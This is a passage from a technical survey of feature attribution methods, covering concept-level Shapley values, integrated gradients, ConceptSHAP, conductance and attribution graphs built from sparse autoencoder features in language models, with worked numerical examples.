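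The companion's score also changes meaning. The variable $x_2$ scores 3 when paired with $x_1$ but −1.5 when paired with c, although its value is still 3 and the product rises with $x_2$ for any positive $x_1$. With c fixed, raising $x_2$ means lowering $x_1$ by the same amount, and the −1.5 is the effect of that exchange. A chart that labels the bar only "x₂" would mislead almost any reader. Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report the choices behind their attributions, including the value function, the reference input and the path. Studies that score a concept should also list its companions.

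### Where a full set exists

Some fields have a natural set of concepts that together describe the input completely. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal or an image as a combination of waves of different frequencies, and the inverse transform recovers the original exactly. Singh and colleagues trained a network to estimate the density of matter in the universe from 100,000 simulated mass maps. Cosmologists would learn little from scores for pixels, but scores for frequency bands showed that the network relied most on structures roughly the size of galaxy clusters. This made it more plausible that the network had learned physics rather than artefacts of the simulation.

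They also tested the attribution methods on 500 simulated data sets with a known answer. In each, the class depended on whether one randomly chosen frequency was above its median. A network learned the task from the untransformed data, and each method had to identify the frequency. Integrated gradients failed in 4.2% of cases, SHAP in 4.0% and DeepLIFT in 3.6%, with margins of error of nearly one percentage point. Contextual decomposition, which splits a network's internal computation into a part due to chosen features and a remainder, failed in 0.4%.

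*Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends integrated gradients to transformed features, including the complex numbers that a Fourier transform produces. The change of variables makes some baselines easier to define. For example, an analyst can remove one frequency from a recording and use the result as the baseline.

Such a set is seldom available for tabular data. Wealth and family size would need two more companions to cover their four Titanic columns, and there are no obvious candidates. The baseline can also rule out some companions. For example, the ratio $x_1/x_2$ is undefined at (0, 0), so it cannot be the companion of c when that point is the baseline.

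If T loses information, some different inputs share the same concept values, so T has no exact inverse. Singh and colleagues note that the explanation may then need the residual, the part of x that the concepts fail to reconstruct. Like a companion variable, the residual completes the set, but it rarely has a name that would help a reader.

### Changes of variable that leave the scores alone

Replacing an input with a one-to-one function of that input alone, such as its logarithm, doesn't change any coalition's value, because knowing the new variable is the same as knowing the old one. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves this for Shapley values that divide up the variance of an output, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves it for single predictions. The units of a concept therefore don't affect its Shapley value.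 These results don't cover concepts such as $x_1 + x_2$, which mix variables.

Unlike Shapley values, integrated gradients scores can change when a variable is transformed nonlinearly, because the transformation bends the integration path. Changing a variable's units or zero point does not affect the scores. If $u = x_1^2$ replaces $x_1$ in the product, the model becomes $\sqrt{u}\,x_2$, and the scores at (2, 3) change from 3 and 3 to 2 for $u$ and 4 for $x_2$, while the Shapley values remain 3 and 3.

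Recording a variable more coarsely is a different case because it discards information. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that common data preparation steps, such as binning a continuous variable, can substantially change SHAP scores even if the classifier stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) confirms this in a controlled comparison with LIME. Binning changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but a large majority of cases received materially different SHAP scores. The ranking of features by overall importance hardly changed. An age group is a simple concept function of age, so these results suggest that even concepts built from one variable need care when the explanation concerns a single person.

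### Inputs that cannot exist

With c and $x_2$ as the variables, the Shapley calculation requires the output for c = 0 and $x_2 = 3$. These values imply $x_1 = -3$, which is impossible if $x_1$ is a count, such as the number of siblings aboard a ship.

A concept's score can depend on the model's output for impossible inputs like this one. Suppose that a second model also returns $x_1x_2$ for all counts, but returns 0 whenever an input is negative. The two models agree on every possible case. In the second model, however, $x_2$ alone gives an output of 0 instead of −9, so the scores of c and $x_2$ change from 7.5 and −1.5 to 3 and 3.

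Pairing c with the difference has the same problem. When k = −1 and c is at its baseline of 0, $x_1$ is −0.5. For counts from a table, any companion that mixes variables is likely to produce negative or fractional values somewhere.

Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that unrealistic combinations can also distort Shapley values for ordinary inputs. Integrated gradients is less exposed to this problem. A linear change of variables maps a straight line onto a straight line, so the method uses the same inputs between (0, 0) and (2, 3) for all three choices of companion. Some of these inputs are fractional, such as (1, 1.5), but none is negative. The second model would therefore still give c a score of 7.5 with $x_2$ as the companion.

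*Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) applies Shapley values to semantic features of images and other complex data. The method combines feature values from different inputs, then transforms the combination back into a full input for the model. Whether the result looks like a real input depends on the transformation and on which features the analyst combines.

### Adding a concept to the original variables

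It might seem simpler to keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ and add c as a third variable. The trouble is that the model then has no unique formula. Because c always equals $x_1 + x_2$, all of these describe the same product:

| Formula | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (c − x₂)x₂ | 0 | −1.5 | 7.5 |
| x₁(c − x₁) | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the dummy property, since c does not appear in the formula in the first row, $x_1$ in the second or $x_2$ in the third. The property is reasonable for each formula but cannot hold for all of them at once, because a variable can be absent from one formula and essential in another.

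Any other method with the same properties has the same conflict. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that if a model depends on a single variable, any method that satisfies completeness and the dummy property must give that variable the entire difference from the baseline. For example, take the model $x_1 + x_2$ at (2, 3), and let $c = x_1 + x_2$. If the model is written as $c$, the method must give $c$ a score of 5 and the inputs 0. If it is written as $x_1 + x_2$, the method must give $c$ a score of 0, and completeness then requires the inputs' scores to sum to 5.

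Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks receive equal attributions if they give equal outputs for all inputs. An explanation based on the formula the programmer wrote fails this requirement, because it can change when someone rewrites the formula without changing any output.

### The average output given a concept

There is a way to score c without a full set. Instead of asking what the model returns when c has some value and the companions have others, one can ask for the average output among cases with the same value of c:

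$$v(\{c\}) = E[f(X) \mid c(X) = c(x)]$$

This is the conditional average applied to a concept. It uses only inputs from the data distribution, and it requires a formula for c but not an inverse.

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The product has a mean of 0. Since $x_1x_2 = (c^2 - k^2)/4$, and k is independent of c with a variance of 2,

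$$E[x_1x_2 \mid c] = \frac{c^2 - 2}{4}$$

For c = 5 this is 5.75, so the concept accounts for 5.75 of the 6 units between the average and the prediction. The remaining 0.25, which the concept does not explain, arises because the two inputs, 2 and 3, are closer together than usual for a pair with this sum. When two numbers have a given sum, their product is larger the closer they are.

The result depends on the data. If $x_1$ has a variance of 4 and $x_2$ a variance of 1, most of any unusual sum tends to come from $x_1$. Among cases with a sum of 5, $x_1$ averages 4 and $x_2$ averages 1, and the formula becomes

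$$E[x_1x_2 \mid c] = 0.16c^2 - 0.8$$

The concept now accounts for only 3.2 of the 6 units, although the model, the input and the concept are the same. As in the cholesterol example, neither figure gives the effect of setting the sum to 5.

The same rule works for several concepts, with each treated as a player in the Shapley formula. With standard normal inputs, c scores 5.75 when paired with the difference, which scores 0.25, and 5.875 when paired with $x_2$, which scores 0.125. The choice of second concept still affects the score of c, but much less than it did with a fixed baseline.

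Redundant concepts no longer cause a contradiction either, since the average output given any set of facts is the same however one writes the model. With $x_1$, $x_2$ and c as the variables, the average output is 0 given either input alone and 5.75 given c alone, and any two of the three determine the output exactly. The Shapley values are about 1.04 for each input and 3.92 for c. However, including c lowers the inputs' scores, which would be 3 each without it. Adding another redundant concept would divide the credit again.

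Conditional averages can give a non-zero score to a concept that the model does not use, just as they can to a single variable. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applied them to a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of the ten variables, but the other seven received non-zero scores. A wealth concept could likewise get a large score in a model that uses only age.

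Sparse data can also make a concept seem to explain everything, because if no other row has the same value of c, the average given c is the prediction itself. An analyst could construct such a concept. For two counts below 10, the quantity $10x_1 + x_2$ determines both, so it would account for the whole prediction of any model that uses only them. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over rows whose values lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the case. This reduced the sensitivity to exact matches, but the scores changed with the width of the window, and they found no clear rule for choosing it.

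### Concepts without an inverse

Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, build a practical method on a similar idea. They point out that SHAP with interpretable features normally requires an invertible transformation, which concepts formed by abstraction or aggregation cannot have. One of their examples is a classifier that rates the attractiveness of faces. An analyst can compute from a photograph whether someone is smiling or wearing earrings, but these facts do not determine the pixels. Latent SHAP works as follows:

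1. Mix the original features of x with those of background cases, run the model on the mixtures, and record each output along with the concept values.
2. For each coalition of concepts, keep the concept values of x for its members and take the other concept values from the background cases.
3. Estimate the output for each such combination as a weighted average of the recorded outputs, with more weight on cases that have similar concept values.
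4. Compute Shapley values from these estimates, as Kernel SHAP does.

The third step replaces the missing inverse with an average over similar cases. Even when all the concepts of x are known, this average may differ from the model's prediction for x, so the scores may not add up to that prediction. The first step can also produce unrealistic mixtures, which affect the averages.

*PiCo* (2026) explains models of geographic data in terms of physical concepts. It fits a second classifier that receives only the concept values, and applies SHAP to that classifier. For each coalition, it fills in the missing concepts with values from background samples. Averaging the absolute scores over many samples gives each concept an overall importance for each class. Although the scores describe the second classifier exactly, they apply to the original model only to the extent that the two rely on the concepts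 in the same way.

### Concept completeness and ConceptSHAP

All these methods raise the question of how much of the model a set of concepts captures. A set that does well on one input may still miss much of the model. With standard normal inputs, for example, c accounts for 96% of the prediction at (2, 3) but only half of the variance of the product across all inputs.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this for a whole data set. They split a network at a hidden layer and represent each concept by a direction in the layer's activations. An input's score on a concept shows how far its activations point in that direction, with low scores set to 0. A small network g then tries to reconstruct the activations from the concept scores alone, and the remaining layers of the original network turn the reconstruction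 into a prediction. The completeness of the concepts is

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the accuracy with the best possible g, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the original network and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. A value of 1 means that the concepts are enough to classify as accurately as the network does, and 0 means they are no better than guesses.

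ConceptSHAP is the Shapley value with concepts as the players and the completeness of a coalition as its value, so the scores sum to the completeness of the full set. These scores are global because they measure a concept's contribution to accuracy over many cases. Yeh and colleagues also define a version for each class.

Their exclusive-or example shows how ConceptSHAP differs from a score for one prediction. Suppose the model returns the exclusive-or of m independent yes/no concepts, each equally likely to be yes or no. Any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0, because the last concept can still flip the answer, while all m together have a completeness of 1. By symmetry, each concept has a ConceptSHAP score of 1/m. With two concepts, each scores 1/2, although each has an ordinary Shapley value of 0 at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0).

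Yeh and colleagues search for directions that make the set of concepts as complete as possible, while rewarding concepts that resemble their closest image patches or phrases and differ from one another. People name each concept only afterward, by looking at the examples closest to it.

They first tested this search on artificial images that could contain up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Twenty people looked at examples of the concepts found by several methods and chose the shape the examples had in common. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, 3.8 with k-means clustering and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier concept discovery method.

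On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the search produced 53 concepts after near-duplicates were removed. One concept, whose closest examples showed grass, was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. This is useful to know because grass is part of the background, not the animal.

For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The network's accuracy was 0.9, so if guessing is right half the time, the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 0.89. To check how the concepts affect predictions, Yeh and colleagues added five typical phrases for a concept to the end of every test review. The average prediction, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 before they added the phrases.

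| Frequent words in the concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four ConceptSHAP scores are positive, although two concepts lower the prediction and two raise it, because the value function is accuracy and a sign of a bad review is as useful for accuracy as a sign of a good one. The scores also don't follow the size of the effect, since the openly hostile phrases change the prediction most but the second concept has the highest score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first might miss.

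The four scores sum to 0.901, but efficiency requires them to sum to 0.97. The scores and the total therefore probably come from different estimates, and the small difference between 0.280 and 0.306 deserves little weight.

Analysts can also use ConceptSHAP with concepts they have chosen themselves, as Toker and colleagues did when they combined it with TCAV.

Later work separates the completeness of a set of concepts from the scores for individual predictions. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function of the input. It measures incompleteness as the root mean squared error between the model's outputs, not the true labels, and their best reconstruction from the concepts. Under squared error, the best reconstruction is the average output given the concepts. For the product of standard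 normal inputs and the single concept c, the error is about 0.71, while the product's standard deviation is 1.

Kůr and colleagues then examine three simple rules for individual predictions. Insertion adds one concept to the baseline, occlusion removes one concept from the full input, and gradient-times-input multiplies each concept's value by its derivative. If the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values, all three rules give the same scores and the scores add up correctly. The product with c and $x_2$ as its variables shows what can happen otherwise:

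| Rule | Score of c | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Gradient-times-input | 15 | −3 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 7.5 | −1.5 | 6 |

With two variables, the Shapley value is the average of insertion and occlusion, so it gives the correct total. For the three simpler rules, Kůr and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that depends on how sharply the model curves. The limit held in their tests on an image network, but for curved functions it was hundreds or thousands of times the actual error, which made it of little practical use.

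## Attribution to units inside a network

When an analyst computes a concept from the inputs, someone has to choose its companion variables. For a unit inside a neural network, the network's structure already determines them. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) splits a network at a hidden layer and writes it as

$$F(x) = G(H(x))$$

H maps the input to the activations of the layer's units, and G maps these activations to the output. Wherever G is smooth, it has a partial derivative with respect to each activation. This derivative measures how the output changes with that activation when the layer's other activations are held fixed and units in later layers respond as usual.

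The derivative with respect to a unit's activation exists even if no input could change that activation alone. Suppose that the three units of a layer compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. As with any redundant concept, no input can change the third activation alone, but an experimenter can overwrite it and run the remaining layers. The network's weights also determine which of the many equivalent formulas applies. If the later layers do not use the third unit, the derivative with respect to its activation is zero.

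### Conductance

To turn these derivatives into amounts of output, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, carry integrated gradients through a unit. They define the conductance of a unit y as

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with both derivatives taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the line from the baseline to the input. Term i is the part of input i's score that passes through y. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, show that the sum over inputs simplifies to

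$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

As the input moves along the line, the unit's activation changes in small steps. Conductance multiplies each step by the derivative of the network's output with respect to that activation at that point and adds up the results.

By the chain rule, the sum of $\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{d\alpha}$ over all the units of a layer is $\frac{dF}{d\alpha}$. Its integral is $F(x) - F(x')$, so the conductances of a layer sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. This holds only if every path from the input to the output passes through the layer. It also applies only within a single layer, since a unit in an early layer acts through units in later ones, and adding scores across layers would count the same effect more than once.

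Conductance does not depend on the scale used to represent a quantity in a unit. Replacing $x_1$ with $u = x_1^2$ as an input to the product $x_1x_2$ changed the integrated gradients scores. But if a network takes $x_1$ as an input, computes $u$ in a hidden layer and returns $\sqrt{u}\,x_2$, the conductances of $u$ and $x_2$ at (2, 3) are still 3 each. This is because the calculation follows the values $u$ takes as $x_1$ moves steadily from 0 to 2, rather than a straight line from the first value of $u$ to the last.

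### Networks with identical outputs

Two networks can compute the product from different hidden units. Network A computes $h = x_1 + x_2$ and $k = x_1 - x_2$ and returns $(h^2 - k^2)/4$. Network B computes h, passes on $x_2$ unchanged and returns $(h - x_2)x_2$. At (2, 3), with the baseline (0, 0), the conductances are:

| Network | Unit | Part from x₁ | Part from x₂ | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
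| A | x₁ + x₂ | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| A | x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| B | x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| B | x₂ | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In both networks, the parts from each input sum to 3, which is that input's ordinary integrated gradients score. The unit $x_1 + x_2$ has the same activation in both networks for every input, but it scores 6.25 in A and 7.5 in B. The concept received the same scores when it was treated as a variable alongside these companions. If $x_2$ bypassed the hidden layer in B, $x_1 + x_2$ would be the layer's only unit, and its score of 7.5 would exceed the whole prediction of 6.

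Shrikumar and colleagues list implementation invariance as one of the benefits that conductance inherits from integrated gradients. Implementation invariance means that networks with equal outputs get equal scores. The property is much narrower for hidden units than for inputs, because it covers networks that share the whole layer and differ only in how they compute the output from it.

The two scores describe a real difference between the networks. If an experimenter sets the sum unit to 0 and leaves the other unit alone, A returns −0.25 and B returns −9. Someone who wants to repair or edit network A needs to know about its sum unit. But if a loan applicant wants to know how total income affects the decision, it would be odd for the answer to change when the bank installs a network with exactly the same outputs.

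### Tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to an image classifier with 5,484 filters. A filter is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image, and its conductance is the sum of the units' conductances. Some filters had high conductance across many images, including one that responded to glare and one that responded to red regions.

For each of 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how much the score of the predicted class fell. The correlation between conductance and this drop was 0.79. Multiplying each activation by its derivative gave a higher correlation, 0.92, but they argue that the test favours this simpler method because removing a single filter resembles taking a derivative. The result was clearer when they removed several filters together,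 and it took an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters to change the predicted class. An earlier method called internal influence averages the derivatives without multiplying them by the change in activation. Switching off its top ten filters changed the prediction for only five of the 100 images.

They also trained new classifiers to tell five kinds of object apart using only a few filters. With five filters chosen by conductance, accuracy averaged 69% over four such tasks, compared with 57% for filters chosen by activation times derivative. With 20 filters, the averages were closer, at 88% and 84%.

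Shrikumar and colleagues found less benefit in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of units in a layer that had moved furthest from their baseline activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the derivative times the distance from the baseline, so averaging along the path did not reduce the error. DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards by fixed rules, had an error of 145.7 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance. However, two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepLIFT scores, even for their inputs.

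### Shapley values through chains of models

One can also treat the units of a layer as players in the Shapley formula and give missing units their baseline activations. For networks A and B, this produces the same scores as conductance. Passing the scores back to earlier layers or to the inputs requires another rule.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, give such a rule for any chain in which the outputs of some models are inputs to others. They score the inputs of the last model first. Let $\psi_k$ be the score of an intermediate quantity $y_k$, and $y'_k$ its value for the baseline input. If $\hat\phi_{jk}$ is the score of input j in an explanation of $y_k$, the input's score for the whole chain is

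$$\psi_j = \sum_k \hat\phi_{jk}\,\frac{\psi_k}{y_k - y'_k}$$

The fraction converts each unit of change in $y_k$ into an amount of final output, and the rule sets the fraction to 0 if $y_k$ has not changed. In network A, the sum unit has a score of 6.25 and has risen by 5, so its fraction is 6.25 / 5 = 1.25. The difference unit has a score of −0.25 and has fallen by 1, so its fraction is −0.25 / −1 = 0.25. The score of $x_1$ is 2 × 1.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 3, and that of $x_2$ is 3 × 1.25 − 3 × 0.25 = 3.

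Chen and colleagues prove that the scores at every stage sum to the prediction minus the baseline output if the explanation of each model is efficient. If all the models are linear, the scores are exact Shapley values. Otherwise they are approximations, and they can depend on where one model ends and the next begins.

For example, at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), the minimum of two variables gives each variable a Shapley value of 1/2. The minimum equals $x_2 - r$, where $r = \max(x_2 - x_1, 0)$. If an analyst computes exact Shapley values for r as a single model, the rule also returns 1/2 for each variable's contribution to the minimum. If the analyst splits r into a subtraction followed by a cutoff at 0, the rule returns 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Both pairs sum to the prediction, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

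In the main application, a bank's model uses a simulated fraud score and a simulated credit score to predict whether an applicant will repay a home equity loan. The bank's own explanation gives both scores high attributions but does not show which data produced them. With the rule, the bank sends each attribution back to the company that produced the score, and the company divides it among its own data. The companies need to agree on a set of baselines but need not share their models. The credit score's attribution depended heavily on the time since the applicant's last late payment. When Chen and colleagues removed the five features with the highest attributions, out of 22, the new method did about as well as the best methods that need access to every model, and it was several orders of magnitude faster.

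A credit score is an unusually convenient intermediate concept because people already have a name for it, the system actually computes it, and the variables that receive attribution alongside it are the bank model's other inputs.

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) builds the Shapley calculation into the network itself. The basic component is a small function, usually of two to four inputs, that returns the inputs' Shapley values instead of a single number. A shallow network adds the outputs of many such components, and its scores are exact because Shapley values are additive. A deep network uses the scores from one layer as the inputs to the next, and its scores are guaranteed to satisfy only local accuracy and missingness.

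The deep networks' average distance from the exact values was 0.05 on a yeast protein data set and 0.02 on a breast cancer data set. Deep SHAP, a standard approximation, gave distances of 0.31 and 0.12 for the same networks. The deep network classified 82.1% of small colour photographs correctly, compared with 80.0% for a similar ordinary network and 99.7% for the best model at the time. These networks have a score at every layer, but each score still belongs to an original input, such as a pixel, so the method does not attribute anything to new concepts.

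### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Individual units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes their scores hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations a as a combination of learned directions called features:

$$a = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature i, $f_i$ is its coefficient, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of the activations that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Only a few coefficients are nonzero for each input. Raising $f_i$ by 1 while the other coefficients and the error stay fixed moves the activations by $v_i$. The derivative of an output m with respect to the feature is therefore $\nabla m(a) \cdot v_i$, which has the same form as the sensitivity to a concept activation vector. The companions now come from the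 autoencoder, and a different autoencoder could give different ones for the same network.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use these derivatives to find the features behind a behaviour of Pythia-70M, a small language model. One of their examples compares "The teacher" with "The teachers". The output m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For each feature, they want to know how m would change if the feature took its value from the second text while the model processed the first. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so they use an approximation called attribution patching:

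$$\widehat{IE}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\bigl(f_i^{\text{second}} - f_i^{\text{first}}\bigr)$$

This method needs only two forward runs of the model and one backward run for all features together. It worked well except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects, so Marks and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients with ten points between the two values. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) adapts the approach to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt.

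To check the selected features, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside the selection with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance on grammatical agreement remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the performance, while about 1,500 ordinary units were needed to preserve half.

The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because one error term can carry far more information than one unit. The errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance of the activations. Removing them from the main stream of activations through the model severely damaged performance, while removing them from the other parts did less harm. Error terms therefore make the attribution complete, but they assign part of the behaviour to something that nobody can name.

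Marks and colleagues also used the features to repair a classifier of professions. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the profession in 61.9% of cases and the gender in 87.4%. After a person picked out the features that seemed irrelevant to the task and the researchers removed them, the answers matched the profession in 88.5% of cases and the gender in 54.0%. This is good evidence that the features had roughly the meanings the person gave them.

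### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph extends these scores to the connections between features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such graphs for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Instead of a sparse autoencoder, they train a transcoder, which imitates what part of the network does to its input. It replaces the layers that process each word position separately. Ameisen and colleagues then freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions, and the factors that rescale the activations. With these fixed, each feature's total input is a weighted sum of earlier features, errors and input words. The connection from feature s to feature t has the weight

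$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of t's total input with respect to it. The connections into a feature sum to its total input, so every feature in the graph has an additive explanation of its own.

To measure a feature's influence on the output over all routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the weights and scale them so that the connections into each node sum to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of these scaled weights, the influence over paths of every length is

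$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative paths from cancelling, but it also removes the direction of the effect. Influence measured this way is closer to importance than to the signed influence of SHAP.

With its largest transcoder in place of the original layers, the 18-layer model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy predictions. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back, so the graph reproduces the output exactly by construction. This match does not show that the graph describes the model's own mechanism. The share of influence that passes through features is more informative. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output ran entirely through features and not through errors, compared with 37% when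 each layer had a separate transcoder.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for public models and described the resulting graphs as a partial view of a model's steps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles images and text.

### Checking the scores by intervention

The graphs describe a substitute for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing features in the original. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. Its graph contains features for a number ending in 6, a number ending in 9 and the combination of the two. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the graph's depiction of a separate path that estimates the size of the sum.

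Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole patterns of change that an intervention caused in the substitute and the original. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two patterns was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

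The individual case studies are a weaker test. The researchers usually changed several features together, often reversed their activations instead of removing them, and reported the layer range with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns frozen during these interventions, so the tests could not expose errors caused by freezing them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) adds a control set of random features from outside the concept groups, with the same number of features in each layer. Without such a control, a large effect might only show that changing many features disturbs a model.

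### Joint effects and changing selections

Additive scores miss joint effects between units inside a network, just as they do between inputs. Suppose that two features each contribute 1 to a later feature, which stays off unless its total input exceeds a threshold. The later feature needs both of them if the threshold is 1.5, but only one if it is 0.5. The attribution graph shows the same two connections of weight 1 in both cases.

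Removing one feature at a time can also miss causes, as varying one input at a time did for OR. If an output is the maximum of two features and they are equal, removing either one doesn't change it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which examines problems with counterfactual explanations of networks, explains that the circuit method keeps only features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. This rule would exclude both features from the explanation.

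*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures a related problem in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features, such as the 16 with the highest scores out of 32,768. In 74% to 89% of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. A standard attribution graph misses these changes because it includes only the features that were active before the intervention. For one pair of autoencoders, the graph's median error in predicting the new coefficients was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Adding the predicted changes to all features' scores and reselecting the top 16 reduced the error to 0.121.

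The more accurate coefficients nevertheless predicted the model's own output less well on a test of grammatical agreement. Li explains that the features entering and leaving the autoencoder's selection add up to a larger change than the one in the model. Some of the sudden changes therefore seem to come from the selection rule. Features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in coefficients in the pairs of autoencoders that select a fixed number of features, but only 5% in a pair that does not.

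Freezing the attention patterns hides other joint effects. When a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer "Sally", but not that the model attended to this word because "Aunt" came before it. The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them.

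### Units and human concepts

Even an accurate score is of little use if nobody can say what the unit represents. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept that a network's own filters may be less intuitive than concepts chosen by people, but argue that the filters account for the whole prediction, while the chosen concepts may miss something the network uses.

Learned features are easier to interpret, and people rated those of Marks and colleagues as clearer than ordinary units. But learned features are often narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have more specialised features. A concept like wealth could be spread over dozens of features, each for a different sign of being rich.

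Ameisen and colleagues merge features with similar roles into groups by hand. In their prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", which the model abbreviates to DAG, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the abbreviation, so one group can represent all three features. They tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Attribution to single units seemed to make the analyst's choice of groups unnecessary, but the analyst still has to choose them when a concept covers several units.

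The features can also vary between training runs. Li transferred graphs between autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Much of a graph was lost when each autoencoder kept only its own selected features, and most of the missing part was on features just below the cutoff. The same model and prompt can therefore yield different lists of active concepts, even before anyone names them.
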